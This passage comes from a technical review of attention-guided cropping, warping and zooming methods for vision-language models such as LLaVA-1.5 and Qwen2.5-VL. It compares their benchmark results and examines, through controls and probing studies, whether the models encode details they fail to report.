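Zhang and colleagues also used separate vision models to choose the crop. In one version, CLIP, which scores how well an image matches text, compares four slightly trimmed copies of the image with the question, keeps the best match, and repeats this 20 times. In the other two versions, YOLO detects objects or SAM outlines everything in the image, and CLIP picks the region that best matches the question. On TextVQA, LLaVA-1.5 scored 48.6% with CLIP, 48.8% with YOLO and 49.4% with SAM, barely above the 47.8% it scored without a crop.

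All three versions rely on CLIP to match a region with a question, which could explain why they perform alike. YOLO also detects only a fixed list of object types. But the model's own attention is not always the better guide. On the 109 questions about small details from the 2023 paper by Zhang and colleagues, BLIP-2 scored 33.9% without cropping, 34.8% with an attention-based crop and 36.6% with CLIP's crop. The scores for the two crops differ by only about two answers.

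With LLaVA-1.5, finding the crop by relative attention took 1.16 seconds on a graphics card, about as long as generating seven answer tokens. Gradient weighting took 0.89 seconds. The reported times for YOLO, CLIP and SAM are 0.35, 1.07 and 3.33 seconds, but they match those in the 2023 paper, which lists a different graphics card, so the comparison is only rough. The search takes the same time however long the answer is, so it adds proportionally more time to one-word answers.

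The additional image tokens also take time to process. Dalal, Vashishtha and colleagues (2025) report in *Constructive Distortion* that ViCrop takes three runs of the model and 24.2 trillion operations, compared with one run and 8.5 trillion for LLaVA alone. Shi, Pei and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5-7B with ViCrop answered questions at 42% of its usual rate.

### InstructBLIP's smaller gains

Zhang and colleagues report that InstructBLIP gained less than LLaVA-1.5. They attribute this to InstructBLIP's training, which adjusted only the connector, so the language model never learned to use image tokens. They argue that it therefore can't use the extra ones effectively.

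This explains only part of the results. On V\*, InstructBLIP rose from 35.6% to 42.4% with relative attention, a much smaller gain than LLaVA's. On DocVQA, it gained at most 1.6 points, compared with almost 4 for LLaVA. But on TextVQA, it rose from 33.5% to at least 45.4%, a larger gain than LLaVA's.

The two-stage step accounts for much of the difference on V\*. Without it, gradient-weighted attention added 7.3 points for LLaVA and 6.8 for InstructBLIP. With it, LLaVA's gain doubled to 14.7 points while InstructBLIP's fell to 2.1. InstructBLIP's gradients were probably a poor guide once the picture was split into blocks, most of which do not contain the object. The language model's handling of extra tokens is less likely to be the main problem, because it should have affected the simple crop too.

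Extra image tokens may still lower accuracy in some models. In the 2023 paper, Zhang and colleagues tested two versions of BLIP-2 with different language models. On general questions from VQAv2, attention-based crops raised one version's accuracy from 63.4% to 64.0% but lowered the other's from 51.2% to 47.7%. They suspect that the second language model, which was not trained to follow instructions, performed poorly when the number of image tokens changed.

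### Questions that need several regions

ViCrop adds only one region, so it helps little with counting or with questions about relations between objects. To show whether a dog is to the left of a bicycle, for example, the crop has to include both. In LLaVA-1.5, the crop is at most 672 pixels wide, less than a third of the width of an average V\* image.

A benchmark of very large images, HR-Bench, shows the effect by scoring questions about one object separately from questions about several. Shi, Pei and colleagues ran ViCrop on its version with 4K images:

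| Model | One object, no crop | One object, ViCrop | Several objects, no crop | Several objects, ViCrop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 39.5 | 60.8 | 35.5 | 34.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 41.5 | 66.3 | 44.5 | 40.3 |

Cropping added more than 20 points on questions about one object but slightly lowered scores on the other questions, even though the models still had the full image.

In the 2023 version too, cropping made counting questions and questions beginning with "where" harder for BLIP-2. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a rule that keeps the answer from the uncropped image if a question starts with words such as "how many" or "where is". With attention-based crops, the rule raised VQAv2 accuracy from 64.0% to 64.3%, a small gain given that they had chosen the question types on the same dataset.

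Adding a crop can also make a right answer wrong. Shen and colleagues describe a photograph with the question "What is prohibited when driving on the street?" From the full picture, the model correctly answered "speeding". With an added crop of a sign reading "SLOW DOWN", it answered "slow down", which is what drivers should do. The crop enlarged a relevant sign, but the model copied the sign's text instead of inferring the answer from it.

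### Cropping only when the model is unsure

Shen and colleagues designed LookWise to avoid such errors by cropping only some pictures. The model first answers from the full picture. Its confidence is the average probability of the T tokens in that answer:

C = (1/T) Σₜ P(yₜ)

If the confidence C reaches a threshold, the software keeps the first answer. Otherwise, it crops the image and the model answers again. With a threshold of 0.734, an answer of two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 has a confidence of 0.7, so the software crops the image.

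They support this rule by dividing questions into those where cropping raised the model's confidence and those where it didn't. The first group had lower confidence before cropping. This is weak evidence, because confidence that starts near 1 can barely rise. The groups would differ this way even if confidence didn't predict whether a crop helps.

Accuracy is a better test. These are the results in percent for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, with LookWise's own method of choosing the region:

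| Benchmark | Never crop | Always crop | Crop when unsure | Share of pictures cropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOKVQA | 71.4 | 72.0 | 73.1 | 32 |
| V\* | 75.9 | 85.9 | 86.4 | 77 |

The confidence rule adds little accuracy. On V\*, the model answers only one more question correctly with the rule than when it always crops. The 73.1% on AOKVQA is the best result from three thresholds compared on that benchmark. With a threshold of 0.96 on all benchmarks, the AOKVQA score was 72.2%, almost the same as when the model always crops.

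The rule saves time when most questions are easy. It cut the running time on AOKVQA from about 26 to 13 minutes. On V\*, the time rose from 64 to 78 minutes despite fewer crops, probably because the model had to answer most questions twice.

### Naming the target before looking for it

LookWise gains much more from changing how it chooses the region. Shen and colleagues found that attention recorded from the whole question could miss one of several objects or drift to a more conspicuous one. In one picture, ViCrop's map marked a steel ladder but not the wagon the question also mentioned. In another, attention went to an adult instead of a child.

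Their method works as follows:

1. The model reads the question and names the objects to find, such as "red sign" for "What kind of animal is on the red sign?"
2. It receives a new prompt, "where is the red sign", and the software records attention from the words for the object instead of from the start of the answer.
3. The software chooses a window much as ViCrop does, but from more sizes, and divides each difference by the window's area.
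4. If the question names several objects, the software finds a box for each and crops the smallest region that contains them all.

Dividing by area favours smaller windows. In the grid above, the 2-by-2 window's difference of 10 becomes 2.5 per patch, the same as the 1-by-1 window's. For several objects of the same kind, such as people in a crowd, LookWise instead marks all areas of high attention and removes boxes that largely overlap.

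Without the confidence rule, this method scored 85.9% on V\* with Qwen2.5-VL-3B, compared with 75.9% for ViCrop, and 72.5% on HR-Bench with 4K images, compared with 66.4%. ViCrop had not improved this model's score on V\*. The comparison changes the prompt, the window sizes and the number of regions together, so it doesn't show how much each contributes. It does show that a crop can fail because the attention map located the region poorly, even when the model could have read the detail in a better crop.

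Search without attention maps can be even more accurate. ZoomEye divides a picture into smaller and smaller parts and has the model evaluate them in turn. On V\*, LLaVA-1.5 scored 83.3% with ZoomEye and 62.8% with LookWise. With Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the gap was only 3 points. LLaVA's coarse grid probably limits how precisely its attention can locate a small object. On HR-Bench with 8K images, ZoomEye took about four times as long as LookWise.

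### Stretching the picture

Dalal and colleagues avoid choosing a region altogether. Their method, AttWarp, stretches the parts of the picture that receive much attention and compresses the rest. It adds up the attention in each column of the picture and makes the column's new width proportional to its share:

new width of column j = W × m(j) / Σₖ m(k)

Here W is the width of the picture and m(j) is the attention in column j. The heights of the rows follow the same rule. Suppose a picture is 400 pixels wide and its four 100-pixel strips receive 10%, 10%, 60% and 20% of the attention. Their new widths are 40, 40, 240 and 80 pixels. The model then answers from the stretched picture alone, with no additional image tokens.

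*Clearer Sight, Fewer Lies* (2026) contrasts cropping, which discards areas of low attention, with warping, which keeps the whole scene. ViCrop limits the loss from cropping by also keeping the original picture. Warping loses detail in the strips it compresses. It also stretches entire rows and columns, so enlarging two objects in opposite corners enlarges the other two corners as well.

Dalal and colleagues found that warping did better than ViCrop on all five benchmarks where they tested both. The table gives accuracy in percent for three of them. For the last column, they repeated the warp, each time with the new attention map, until the map hardly changed.

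| Model and benchmark | Original | ViCrop | Warped once | Warped repeatedly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, TextVQA | 49.3 | 56.3 | 58.1 | 60.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, GQA | 60.5 | 60.9 | 63.7 | 64.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, DocVQA | 18.1 | 22.5 | 25.5 | 27.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, TextVQA | 81.0 | 83.8 | 84.7 | 85.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, GQA | 62.4 | 60.6 | 64.0 | 64.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, DocVQA | 77.3 | 82.5 | 84.1 | 85.3 |

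The GQA rows are the most informative because GQA's questions often concern relations between objects. ViCrop barely changed LLaVA's score and lowered Qwen's, while warping raised both.

Dalal and colleagues also examined 150 questions by hand. LLaVA answered 61 wrongly with the original images and 42 with the warped ones. Errors about fine details fell from 12 to 3. Errors in which the model attended to the wrong object did not decrease, and any method that relies on the model's own attention is likely to have the same limitation.

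### Training a region predictor

Shi, Pei and colleagues use attention only to create training data. They run the model on ordinary questions, record attention from its own answers in the middle layers, and use each attention map to label image patches. They first remove attention sinks, which they recognize by the unusual length of the tokens' vectors. Patches with at least 20% of the highest remaining weight are then labelled relevant, and those with at most 10% background. They leave patches in between unlabelled, along with any other patches inside the box around the relevant ones.

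A small network then learns to predict these labels. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, it consists of three trainable layers on top of the model's first 15 layers, which stay unchanged, so it can find the region before the model finishes its first run.

Patches are left unlabelled because attention is a useful but unreliable guide to where the answer is. On TextVQA, only about 40% of the patches with high attention lay inside the true box, the region that contained the answer, compared with about 10% of the patches with low attention.

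Cleaning up the labels improved the crops. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 57.6% on V\* with crops taken directly from the attention map, 61.3% with crops from a network trained to copy the map, and 68.6% with crops from a network trained on the selective labels. Removing sinks made no further difference on V\* but raised accuracy on text.

Labels based on the model's own answers worked better than labels based on correct answers, with averages of 62.6% and 60.7% over four benchmarks. Shi, Pei and colleagues suggest that the model's attention while reading an answer it didn't write differs from its normal attention, which makes it harder for the network to learn.

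With its final settings, the predictor raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on TextVQA from 46.1% to 58.8%, compared with 57.2% for ViCrop. It was also faster, running at 62% of the model's normal throughput, compared with 42% for ViCrop.

### Gains on Qwen2.5-VL

Qwen2.5-VL, from 2025, is the newest model that several of these papers test. The table gives its accuracy in percent before and after each method.

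| Method | Size of the model | TextVQA | V\* | HR-Bench, 8K images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViCrop, run by Shen and colleagues | 3B | | 75.9 → 75.9 | 58.9 → 64.9 |
| LookWise | 3B | | 75.9 → 86.4 | 58.9 → 70.0 |
| Region predictor | 3B | 76.9 → 79.7 | 73.3 → 81.2 | 58.9 → 65.3 |
| Region predictor | 7B | 81.1 → 83.5 | 78.0 → 89.5 | 63.6 → 73.5 |

On TextVQA, the predictor adds less than 3 points to Qwen2.5-VL, compared with almost 13 for LLaVA-1.5-7B, as one would expect if the newer model can already make out most of the text. Qwen's gain might be even smaller with more image tokens, because Shi, Pei and colleagues limited it to 576 on that benchmark, far fewer than it can use. The predictor still adds 6 to 12 points to Qwen on V\* and HR-Bench, which have very large pictures and where they allowed up to 4,096 tokens.

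ViCrop, LookWise and AttWarp all average attention over the heads of a layer. Kang and colleagues found that some individual heads locate objects much more clearly than an average does, so crops based on a few selected heads might be more accurate.

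## Why cropping helps, and what the gain proves

When a crop turns a wrong answer into a right one, it is tempting to conclude that the model couldn't make out the detail before. But a crop changes several things at once, and each needs its own control:

| What the crop changes | Control |
|---|---|
| The model gets a second image and a second pass | A crop of the same size from a random place, or noise |
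| The crop is a hint about where to look | Highlighting the region or repeating its image tokens, without new pixels |
| The crop contains fewer distractors | Masking the background, or a crop without enlargement |
| The object gets more image tokens | An enlarged crop of the picture as the model received it, after shrinking |
| The object gets pixels that shrinking had removed | The same enlarged crop, taken from the original picture |

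The controls overlap somewhat. Masking the background, for example, also shows the model where to look.

Zhang and colleagues report no random-crop control for ViCrop. Their closest comparison uses crops chosen by CLIP, YOLO and SAM, which also gave the model a second image. These crops barely helped LLaVA-1.5 on TextVQA, so adding a second image explains little of that model's gain from attention-guided crops. InstructBLIP gained 3.0 to 6.1 points from the tools' crops and about 12 from attention-guided ones. Some of the tools' crops must have contained the answer, so random crops would probably have helped less than the tools' crops did.

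### Enlarging what the model already received

Ge, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?*, ran most of these controls on three open models. They gave each model a shrunken picture and selected the questions it answered wrongly from that picture alone but correctly when they added a crop of the true region from the original. They left out questions that a random crop of the same size also corrected.

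For each remaining error, they replaced the successful crop with other ways of giving the model a second look. The table gives the percentage of errors each one corrected, with the result for a random region in brackets. The questions come from V\* and ZoomBench, two sets of questions about fine details. The pictures had at most half their original pixels.

| Second look at the true region | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B | InternVL3-8B |
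|---|---|---|---|
| Its existing image tokens, repeated after the picture | 4 (1) | 9 (4) | 8 (1) |
| Its existing image tokens, without the rest of the picture | 13 (7) | 21 (14) | 25 (14) |
| The shrunken picture with the background masked | 23 (9) | 38 (15) | 32 (15) |
| A crop of the shrunken picture, not enlarged | 20 (2) | 27 (4) | 21 (2) |
| A crop of the shrunken picture, enlarged | 67 (1) | 65 (2) | 74 (2) |

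Enlarging the crop made by far the biggest difference, even though it added no information about the object. If a region fills 3 by 3 tokens and the enlarged crop fills 256, each side becomes about 5.3 times as long (√(256/9)). The detail was evidently already in the pixels, but these models couldn't use it until it was spread over more tokens. This supports the version of the resolution view in which the encoder receives the detail but represents it with too few tokens.

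Repeating the region's tokens helped little, so a hint about where to look is not enough to fix most of these errors. The result is weaker evidence that the tokens lacked the detail, because the models were not trained on blocks of tokens cut from the middle of another picture.

The more a picture was shrunk, the more often the model needed new pixels to correct its answer. When the picture had 17 times fewer pixels than the original, 23% to 50% of the corrections required new pixels, depending on the benchmark. When it had four times fewer, 12% to 23% did. LLaVA-1.5 was not in the study, but its input has about 7 times fewer pixels than an average TextVQA picture and about 31 times fewer than an average V\* picture. Lost pixels may therefore explain more of its gain on V\* than on TextVQA.

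Ge and colleagues also varied the amount of enlargement. Enlarging helped with questions about objects up to 6 to 12 times the original side length, but with questions about text it stopped helping by 4 times and then made the results worse. With the best enlargement for each question, 68% to 94% of the errors at the strongest shrinking could be corrected without new pixels.

These percentages cover only errors that a crop of the true region corrects. Cropping also made some correct answers wrong.

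### Distractors

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *HiDe* that cropping works mainly because it removes the background. Enlarging V\* pictures without cropping them gave no stable gain for Qwen2.5-VL or InternVL3, and sometimes lowered accuracy on questions about several objects. Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy rose steadily as they masked more of the background at a fixed resolution. Trimming the blank areas left by the mask raised it further, and adding blank space lowered it.

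The first test does not isolate object size, because enlarging the whole picture also gives the background more tokens. The masks followed the true regions, so they helped the model find the object and also removed distractors. Still, object size does not easily explain the trimming result, because the object stayed the same while the number of blank tokens changed.

Ge and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the two studies. On V\*, masking or cropping without enlargement corrected 29% to 41% of the selected errors when images were shrunk the most, and it corrected most of them near full resolution. Distractors may therefore matter more once the model already receives enough detail. Even at full resolution, cropping to the true region raised the two Qwen models' accuracy on V\* by 11 to 15 points, a gain that could not have come from new pixels.

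Random masks corrected 9% to 15% of errors in the table above, although they usually hid the object. Many of the questions are multiple-choice, so some wrong answers will become right after almost any change to the image. Researchers who count corrected answers without a random control will attribute these chance corrections to the crop too.

### How much error remains after a perfect crop

The size groups that Zhang and colleagues published for TextVQA make it possible to estimate how much of the potential gain attention-guided crops achieve. Weighting each group by its number of questions gives LLaVA-1.5's overall accuracy without a crop:

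(773 × 39.38 + 2,411 × 47.74 + 1,186 × 50.65) / 4,370 = 47.1%

The same calculation gives 63.9% with crops of the true region. This table is calculated entirely from the published scores.

| | LLaVA-1.5 | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the picture alone (%) | 47.1 | 33.0 |
| Accuracy with the true region added (%) | 63.9 | 60.8 |
| Gain from the true region (points) | 16.8 | 27.7 |
| Gain from attention-guided crops (points) | 7.4 to 8.3 | 12.0 to 12.2 |
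| Share of the possible gain | 44% to 49% | 43% to 44% |
| Points still missing with the true region | 36.1 | 39.2 |

The shares are approximate because the attention-guided scores cover all 5,000 validation questions, while the size groups cover only 4,370. The shares also depend on the cropping method. *Head-Aware Visual Cropping* (2026), which selects heads and combines their maps, raised LLaVA-1.5's score from 46.9% to 57.6%, which is about 64% of the gain from true crops.

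The share doesn't measure how often attention found the right region. ViCrop can find the right region but enlarge it less than a tight crop would, because its windows are usually larger. Cropping also makes some answers worse, and these losses offset some of the gains in the scores.

The model still loses about 36 points even when it receives an enlarged crop of the right region. Small size can't be the main reason for all of this loss, because the loss is greater for large regions (43 points) than for small ones (30 points).

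Part of the remainder comes from the benchmark. Annotators make mistakes, some questions are ambiguous, and an answer gets full credit only if enough annotators gave it. By the same calculation, GPT-4o still missed about 22 points with the true region added. This suggests that LLaVA-1.5 could not have gained all 36 points, although the 22 points also include GPT-4o's own mistakes.

LLaVA-1.5 also makes errors that do not come from failing to read the letters. When Zhang and colleagues added the output of text-recognition software to the prompt, the model scored 59.8% without a crop and 64.0% with an attention-guided one. The software can misread or miss words, but when it reads them correctly, the model still has to choose the right ones from all the text in the picture.

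### Noise in place of the crop

Some newer models learn to request crops while they reason. DeepEyes, for example, started as Qwen2.5-VL-7B and learned to zoom through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2026) noticed in *Learning to Focus and Precise Cropping* that DeepEyes often stated its answer before cropping and then used the crop to confirm it.

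They tested whether the crop's content mattered by replacing it with random noise or with the true region. They did the same with CoF-sft, which learned to zoom from worked examples. The full picture was limited to 16,384 image tokens in one setting and 1,024 in the other, where the crop still came from the original. The table gives accuracy on V\* in percent.

| Model | Limit on image tokens | Model's own crop | Noise | True region |
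|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 16,384 | 85.9 | 85.4 | 87.5 |
| DeepEyes | 1,024 | 75.9 | 74.8 | 77.5 |
| CoF-sft | 16,384 | 88.5 | 82.2 | 89.0 |
| CoF-sft | 1,024 | 72.8 | 68.1 | 83.8 |

DeepEyes did almost as well with noise as with its own crops. This could mean that most questions didn't need a crop or that its crops missed the evidence, so the researchers ran two stricter tests with the 1,024-token limit.

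The noise test used questions that DeepEyes answered wrongly when forced to answer directly but correctly when it could crop. With noise in place of the crop, it still answered all of them correctly on V\* and the 8K version of HR-Bench, and 80.8% on the 4K version. The crop's visual content therefore can't have corrected most of these answers. The reasoning before the crop, or the different prompt, may have corrected them.

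The true-region test used only questions where the model's crop covered at most 20% of the evidence. Supplying the true region raised accuracy from 55.6% to 60.3% on V\*, from 47.0% to 53.0% on HR-Bench 4K and from 41.7% to 50.0% on HR-Bench 8K. The paper doesn't give the number of questions, but the V\* percentages are consistent with 63. If that is the number, the true region added only three correct answers on V\*.

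Zhao, Tan and colleagues conclude that existing models largely ignore their crops. Their results support this for DeepEyes but much less for CoF-sft. When the full picture was small, CoF-sft gained 11 points from being given the true region, so its own poor crops seem to have been a larger problem than ignoring them.

They suggest that these models learn to neglect crops because the crops in training come from an image with the same resolution as the full picture, so they add nothing new. To test this, they trained a model on shrunken full pictures, with crops taken from the originals. The accuracy gain from supplying the true region instead of noise rose from 3.2 to 11.0 points on V\*, and from 4.5 to 18.5 on HR-Bench 8K. How much a model uses a crop therefore depends partly on whether crops were informative during its training.

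### The returned image and the act of cropping

In *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested six models that can zoom. They compared each model's accuracy with and without the cropping tool, then replaced every crop the model requested with one of the same shape from a random place in the picture. The table gives the results on V\* in percent.

| Model | No tool | Real crops | Random crops | Random crops, answer forced |
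|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3 | 83.3 | 83.8 | |
| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2 | 84.8 | 82.7 | |
| Thyme | 80.2 | 83.2 | 82.2 | |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3 | 87.8 | 23.6 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0 | 86.4 | 38.2 | 69.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2 | 91.1 | 30.4 | 73.0 |

The small change for Thyme is uninformative because the model requested only about one crop per ten questions. DeepEyes requested about one per question, so its result confirms that it hardly used the crops it received.

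The last three models often identified the crop as wrong and kept requesting another until they reached the limit of 12 requests, which counted as a wrong answer. The last column shows their results when the researchers forced them to answer at that point. Wang, Peng and colleagues attribute the remaining drop partly to the loss of useful evidence. But even with forced answers, Qwen3-VL-8B gained only 6.9 points from real crops and lost 18.1 from random ones, which left it well below its score without the tool. Much of the loss must come from the random crops confusing the model.

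A finer test separates the effect of the returned image from the effect of requesting it. Let g be the probability of the correct option minus that of the strongest wrong option. The researchers measured g before a crop, after the real crop, and after a random crop in response to the same request. They define visual evidence gain as

(g after real crop − g before) − (g after random crop − g before)

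If g rises from 0.2 to 0.7 with the real crop and to 0.5 with a random one, the gain is 0.2. The other 0.3 comes from the request and the extra pass. These are the averages on V\*:

| Model | Change in g with the real crop | Change in g with a random crop | Visual evidence gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 0.412 | 0.359 | 0.053 |
| Mini-o3 | 0.113 | 0.051 | 0.063 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.200 | 0.001 | 0.198 |

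A random crop produced 87% of the improvement for DeepEyes, whereas nearly all of Qwen3-VL-8B's improvement came from the image. Qwen3-VL-8B made 64% of its crop requests when g was already above 0.95, so a crop could barely help. The visual evidence gain averaged 0.55 on its other requests.

Wang, Peng and colleagues also classified whole runs, calling a run calibrated if the model was not already sure of the correct answer, at least one crop provided useful evidence, and the model stopped in time. For Qwen3-VL-8B, 21% of runs were calibrated, and these added 7.6 points to accuracy, while the other runs slightly reduced it. But the researchers counted evidence as useful if it moved the model toward the correct answer, so runs selected this way will tend to show a gain.

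### From trained zooming to training-free crops

ViCrop's gains may still depend on what is in the crop, despite the results on DeepEyes. DeepEyes requests a crop after it has started reasoning, when it may already have chosen an answer. ViCrop supplies the crop automatically, and LLaVA-1.5 answers in a word or phrase without first writing a request that could influence the answer. LLaVA-1.5 also receives a much smaller version of the full image than DeepEyes does, so the crop often contains pixels missing from that version.

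Training a model to use a cropping tool can also improve its answers without the tool. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) separates this improvement from gains due to the tool and finds that it accounts for most of the total. The training affected cropping mainly by making it less harmful. ViCrop leaves the model's weights unchanged, so its gains can't come from training.

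By contrast, what the crop showed clearly mattered in tests by Ge and colleagues on models without special training in zooming. Enlarged crops of the true region corrected about two thirds or more of the selected errors, while random crops corrected 1% or 2%. But the researchers supplied the true region, so these tests don't show how much the content matters when the model's attention guides the crop. One could test this by running ViCrop on LLaVA-1.5 with random crops and noise as controls, and reporting separately the wrong answers in which the model's attention was already on the evidence.

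## Whether the correct answer is encoded when the output is wrong

A model that answers "ama" for "moma" may never have had all the letters (the resolution view), or it may have had them and lost them before producing the answer (the readout view). The most direct test is to collect questions the model answered wrongly and train a probe to read the right answers from its internal vectors. If the probe succeeds, the detail was inside the model. Failure is harder to interpret, because a weak probe can miss information that is there.

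Researchers have tried this with colours, materials, shapes, counts and click positions. The results mostly favour the readout view, though several are weaker than they first appear.

### Pictures that conflict with expectation

Models often give a familiar answer even when the picture contradicts it. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) reports that many models gave the same answer to a classic visual illusion even when the visual evidence changed. It lists language habits and low resolution among the likely causes, but we can't tell from the answers alone which is responsible.

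Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, tested ten open models, including LLaVA-1.5, BLIP-2 and Qwen2-VL, on 493 pictures of objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue banana. At each layer, they converted the vector at the last token into word scores and compared the score of the colour in the picture ("blue") with that of the object's usual colour ("yellow"). On average, the colour in the picture overtook the usual colour between 36% and 71% of the way through the layers, depending on the model. They counted a case as a failure if the usual colour had the higher score at the last layer.

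To measure how strongly a model registered the colour, they also ran it on the ordinary picture and took the distance between the two internal vectors, before the layer where "blue" takes over:

encoding strength = ‖h(blue banana) − h(yellow banana)‖

Encoding strength is 0 if the model represents both pictures identically. In the ten models, average encoding strength for successes was 0.81 to 1.20 times the average for failures. The difference was statistically significant in four models, and in three of those, encoding was stronger in the failures. Across 3,451 pairings of a picture with one of the seven smaller models, encoding strength predicted the outcome with an AUROC of 0.528, where 0.5 is chance. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues conclude that the models encode the colour, but expectation then overrides it.

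Unless the researchers rescaled the distances, which the paper doesn't mention, the 0.528 shows little about whether weak encoding leads to errors within one model. The average distance was about 4 in LLaVA-NeXT and 179 in DeepSeek-Janus, so sorting the pooled cases by distance mostly sorts them by model. The ratios for single models are better evidence, and most are close to 1. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, however, the distance was 16% smaller in the failures, as one would expect if some of them were failures of perception.

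Distance also responds to any difference between two pictures, so the researchers trained probes as well. A tenth of the way through the layers, the probes had an AUROC of at least 0.86 in all seven smaller models, and they were about equally confident for successes and failures (0.653 and 0.650 in LLaVA-1.5-7B). These results come closest to the test described above. But the paper suggests improving the probes by training them on specific attribute labels, so the existing ones may have separated altered pictures from ordinary ones, which they could do from traces of the editing, instead of separating blue from other colours.

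Some of the failures may not be wrong answers. InternVL2-8B failed on 43% of the pictures according to the word scores, but in a later experiment on 293 of those pictures, it answered only 16% wrongly.

Another result is close to true by definition. In the seven smaller models, the final gap between the two word scores correlated with the success rate (0.847). A success means that the gap favours the picture's colour, so models with larger average gaps will nearly always have more successes.

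### Attempts to correct the colour

In one intervention, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues copied the internal vectors at a single layer from the run with the yellow banana into the run with the blue one. Copying the vectors for all tokens switched between 60% and 84% of outputs from the colour in the picture to the usual colour, and copying only those for the image tokens had most of that effect. Copying only the last token's vector switched at most 1%.

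The answer therefore depends on what the image tokens contain at that depth. But the exchange in effect shows the model a yellow banana, so "yellow" becomes the correct answer. The exchange doesn't explain why a model says "yellow" when the image tokens come from a blue banana.

Steering is a more relevant test because it tries to correct the errors. The researchers averaged the difference between altered and ordinary pictures over 200 examples and added the resulting direction to every token while the model processed new pictures. The table gives the results at the best layer for each model, with the number of errors calculated from the published accuracy.

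| Model | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Errors before | Errors corrected | Correct answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 86.0 | 87.4 | 41 | 6 | 2 |
| InternVL2-8B | 83.6 | 87.0 | 48 | 16 | 6 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 88.4 | 91.8 | 34 | 11 | 1 |

Steering corrected between 15% and 33% of the errors. A finer method strengthened 50 internal features linked to the altered pictures and weakened 50 linked to the ordinary ones. It gave similar gains of 2.0 to 3.8 points.

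In InternVL2, steering at layer 3 added 3.4 points, while steering near the layer where "blue" overtakes "yellow" added at most 0.3. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues argue that an intervention has to come before the decision forms. But strengthening the colour information early would also help a model that had encoded it too weakly, so the gain doesn't rule out a failure of perception.

### Colours, materials and shapes in ordinary photographs

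*Encoded but Unused* estimates how often models had encoded the evidence for the correct answer when they answered questions about ordinary photographs wrongly. It tests LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B on questions about an object's colour, material or shape. The probe uses only the image tokens, which come before the question and so can't contain information from it.

At each layer, the researchers convert each image token on the object into a ranking of the whole vocabulary. The score for an attribute is the share of competing words that rank below it. Suppose the correct colour is red and, in one token's ranking, "yellow" is 12th, "red" 40th, "green" 90th and "blue" 300th. Two of the three competing colours rank below "red", so its score is 0.67. A small classifier then uses the scores from all layers to predict whether the evidence for "red" is present.

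They compared this with a probe that uses attention to the object. The table gives the AUROC of both.

| What the probe detects | LLaVA, attention | LLaVA, word ranks | Qwen, attention | Qwen, word ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| Colour | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| Material | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Shape | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.87 |

Attention was almost perfect for detecting the object and much poorer for detecting its attributes, as the content view would predict.

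The researchers combined the attention probe for the object with the word-rank probe for the attribute. Both probes detected the evidence in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. The lower bounds, which allow for mistakes by the probes, are 77.5% and 61.0%.

The bound depends on how often the probes find nothing when the evidence is missing. Nobody can observe this rate, so the researchers estimated it by adding noise to the object and measuring how often the probes then found nothing. The published bound for LLaVA implies a rate of about 69%. The probes found nothing in 15.6% of the original errors, so up to 15.6/0.69, or about 22.5%, of those errors may have lacked the evidence. The remaining 77.5% is the lower bound on the share of errors in which the evidence was present.

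The noise test could make this bound too high. The image tokens of a fire engine may rank "red" highly because fire engines are usually red, even if the tokens don't encode the colour of this one. Noise hides the fire engine along with its colour, so the probes would fail to find evidence more often than in real cases where it is missing. It would also help to know how often the probes found evidence for the model's wrong answer.

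The paper then tests whether the model can use the evidence. Increasing attention from all text tokens to the annotated object, at every layer, corrected 25.2% of the errors in which the probes had found evidence and 12% of the errors in which they had not. The probes therefore detect something that matters for the answer. In the corrected cases, the model had apparently been copying too little information from the object, so at least some of the unused evidence was lost during attention.

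### Counts

In *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026) studied counting in two InternVL2 and two Qwen3-VL models. They generated pictures of one to nine shapes on a white background and trained two sets of probes on the vector at the last text token, one to predict the true count and the other to predict the model's own answer.

Most types of probe recovered the true count with an F1 score above 80%. They performed best at earlier layers than the probes for the model's own answer, so the true count appears to be available before the model produces its answer.

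The paper doesn't report the scores separately for wrong answers, but a rough estimate is possible for InternVL2-1B, which answered correctly on only about 26% of the pictures. If the probe was right on 80%, then the probe was right and the model wrong on at least 54 of every 100 pictures, or about 73% of the model's errors. This estimate treats F1 as accuracy, which is reasonable because all nine counts were equally common.

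However, the shapes all had a fixed size, so the total coloured area nearly determines their number. A probe could learn to convert area into a count even if the model itself never does. This objection applies less to CountBench, a set of real photographs that the researchers also tested.

El-Shangiti and colleagues also compared the directions in the vector that the two sets of probes relied on. These directions were almost unrelated for the more flexible probes. The researchers take this as a sign that the model stores the true count in one form and produces its answer from another. Two flexible probes trained on the same labels could also rely on different directions, so comparing such pairs would make the result easier to interpret.

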